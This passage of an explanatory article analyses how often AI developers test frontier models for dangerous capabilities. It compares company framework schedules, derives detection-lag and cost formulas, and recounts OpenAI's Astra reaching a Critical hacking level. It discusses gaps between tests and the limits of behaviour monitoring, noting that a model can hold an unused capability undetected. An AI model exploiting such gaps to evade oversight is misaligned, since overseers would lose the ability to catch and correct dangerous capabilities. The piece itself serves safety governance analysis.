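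Company policies have since adopted some of the same ideas. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, treats any one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on what an AI model can do. But it gives no detection probability for any test, and neither this model nor the simpler lag formula can produce a real forecast without one.

### What the company schedules imply

Developers can schedule tests by calendar time, by training compute, before release, or when a model reaches a lower warning level. The rules at three leading companies differ:

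| Company | Rule | Interval implied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Up to six months between reports |
| OpenAI | Tests before deployment, and a six-monthly decision on whether to update the report on its most capable models | The time between deployments |
| Google DeepMind | An assessment when a model reaches a "tracked" level below the critical one | Depends on how early the tracked level comes |

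Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the clearest calendar rule, although it governs reports rather than tests. Each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If reports come every six months and the tests behind them are perfect and up to date, the next such date falls three months after a crossing on average, and publication follows within another month. The public would then learn of a crossing at most about seven months after it happened, though Anthropic's staff may know much sooner.

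The policy also requires an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly. The 30 days start when the company recognizes the risk, so the rule limits the delay in reporting the risk but not the delay in detecting it.

OpenAI tests covered models before deployment, which protects users but can leave a capability undetected inside the company for a long time. If a model crosses a threshold on day 60 of training and its pre-release tests take place on day 130, staff could work with it for 70 days without knowing it had crossed. The six-monthly review may not shorten this delay, because OpenAI can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and it may need a test to find that out. The company may also run lighter tests "from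 time to time", which implies no fixed interval.

According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels Google DeepMind added in April 2026 trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. If a model takes time w to get from the tracked level to the critical one, tests are run at intervals of Δ, and each test detects the tracked level with probability q, the average warning is w − Δ(1/q − 1/2). With tests every three months that detect the tracked level half the time, the model has to reach that level at least 4.5 months before the critical one for detection to come in time on average.

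Rules based on compute can leave long gaps between tests in long runs. If a developer tests at each fourfold increase in training compute, the last three tests in a 100-day run at constant speed fall on about days 6, 25 and 100, which leaves 75 days without a test. A safety margin could cover this gap if developers could predict what capabilities more compute would add. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold margin, but Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

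All of these intervals are less reliable than they look. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them.

### The detection of Astra's hacking ability

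OpenAI's Astra model illustrates these dates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, rated OpenAI's new models as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might be at the Critical level. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

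The first alarm came 29 days after the July rating, but Astra didn't necessarily gain the capability in that time. The July rating was for different models, and Astra may already have had the capability by then. Only an earlier negative test of Astra itself would put a lower limit on its emergence time.

Confirmation took another 25 days, but OpenAI didn't wait for it and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it had made the August determination. When confirmation is slow, acting on a credible first alarm can shorten the dangerous period more than testing more often would.

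The Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so a test just before release would come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior. If that documentation included capability tests, inspections would take place during training.

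### How often to test

Denser testing shortens the lag in proportion, but each test costs money and staff time. Suppose a test costs c, crossings occur at a rate λ per week, and each week of undetected capability does expected harm worth D. The total weekly cost is

c/Δ + λDΔ(1/q − 1/2)

The first term falls as tests become rarer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

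Δ = √(c / (λD(1/q − 1/2)))

A perfect test that costs $100,000 should be run about every 3.2 weeks if the chance of crossing is 2% a week and the harm is $1 million a week. If the test works only half the time and its misses are independent, the best interval is 1.8 weeks. The harm figure is a guess in any real case, but because the interval depends on its square root, a fourfold error in it changes the interval only twofold. The formula also implies that a fixed schedule is wasteful when the hazard changes. If the hazard quadruples late in training, tests should be run twice as often.

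False alarms favor less frequent testing. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 22% with monthly testing and 65% with weekly testing. Responding to an alarm can be expensive. After the preliminary evidence about Astra and a separate security incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. If a false alarm costs A and happens with probability α per test, the expected cost of each test rises from c to c + αA. A 2% chance of a $5 million delay doubles the cost per test in the example above and lengthens the best interval for a perfect test to 4.5 weeks.

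A developer can reduce the chance of acting on a false alarm by running a cheap test often and following each alarm with a more thorough test. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this design in OpenAI's 2025 policy, which pairs cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent "Deep Dives". If the thorough test correctly dismisses 95% of false alarms, the yearly chance of acting on a false alarm under weekly testing falls from 65% to about 5%. The thorough test will also dismiss some real crossings. If the cheap test detects 80% of real crossings and the thorough test confirms 90% of those, the combined q is 0.72.

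Nearly continuous inspection is possible for some risks. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for its most capable models. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But this system is designed to detect dangerous behavior, and a model can have a dangerous capability for months without using it. Finding an unused capability still requires someone to test for it with elicitation good enough to bring it out.
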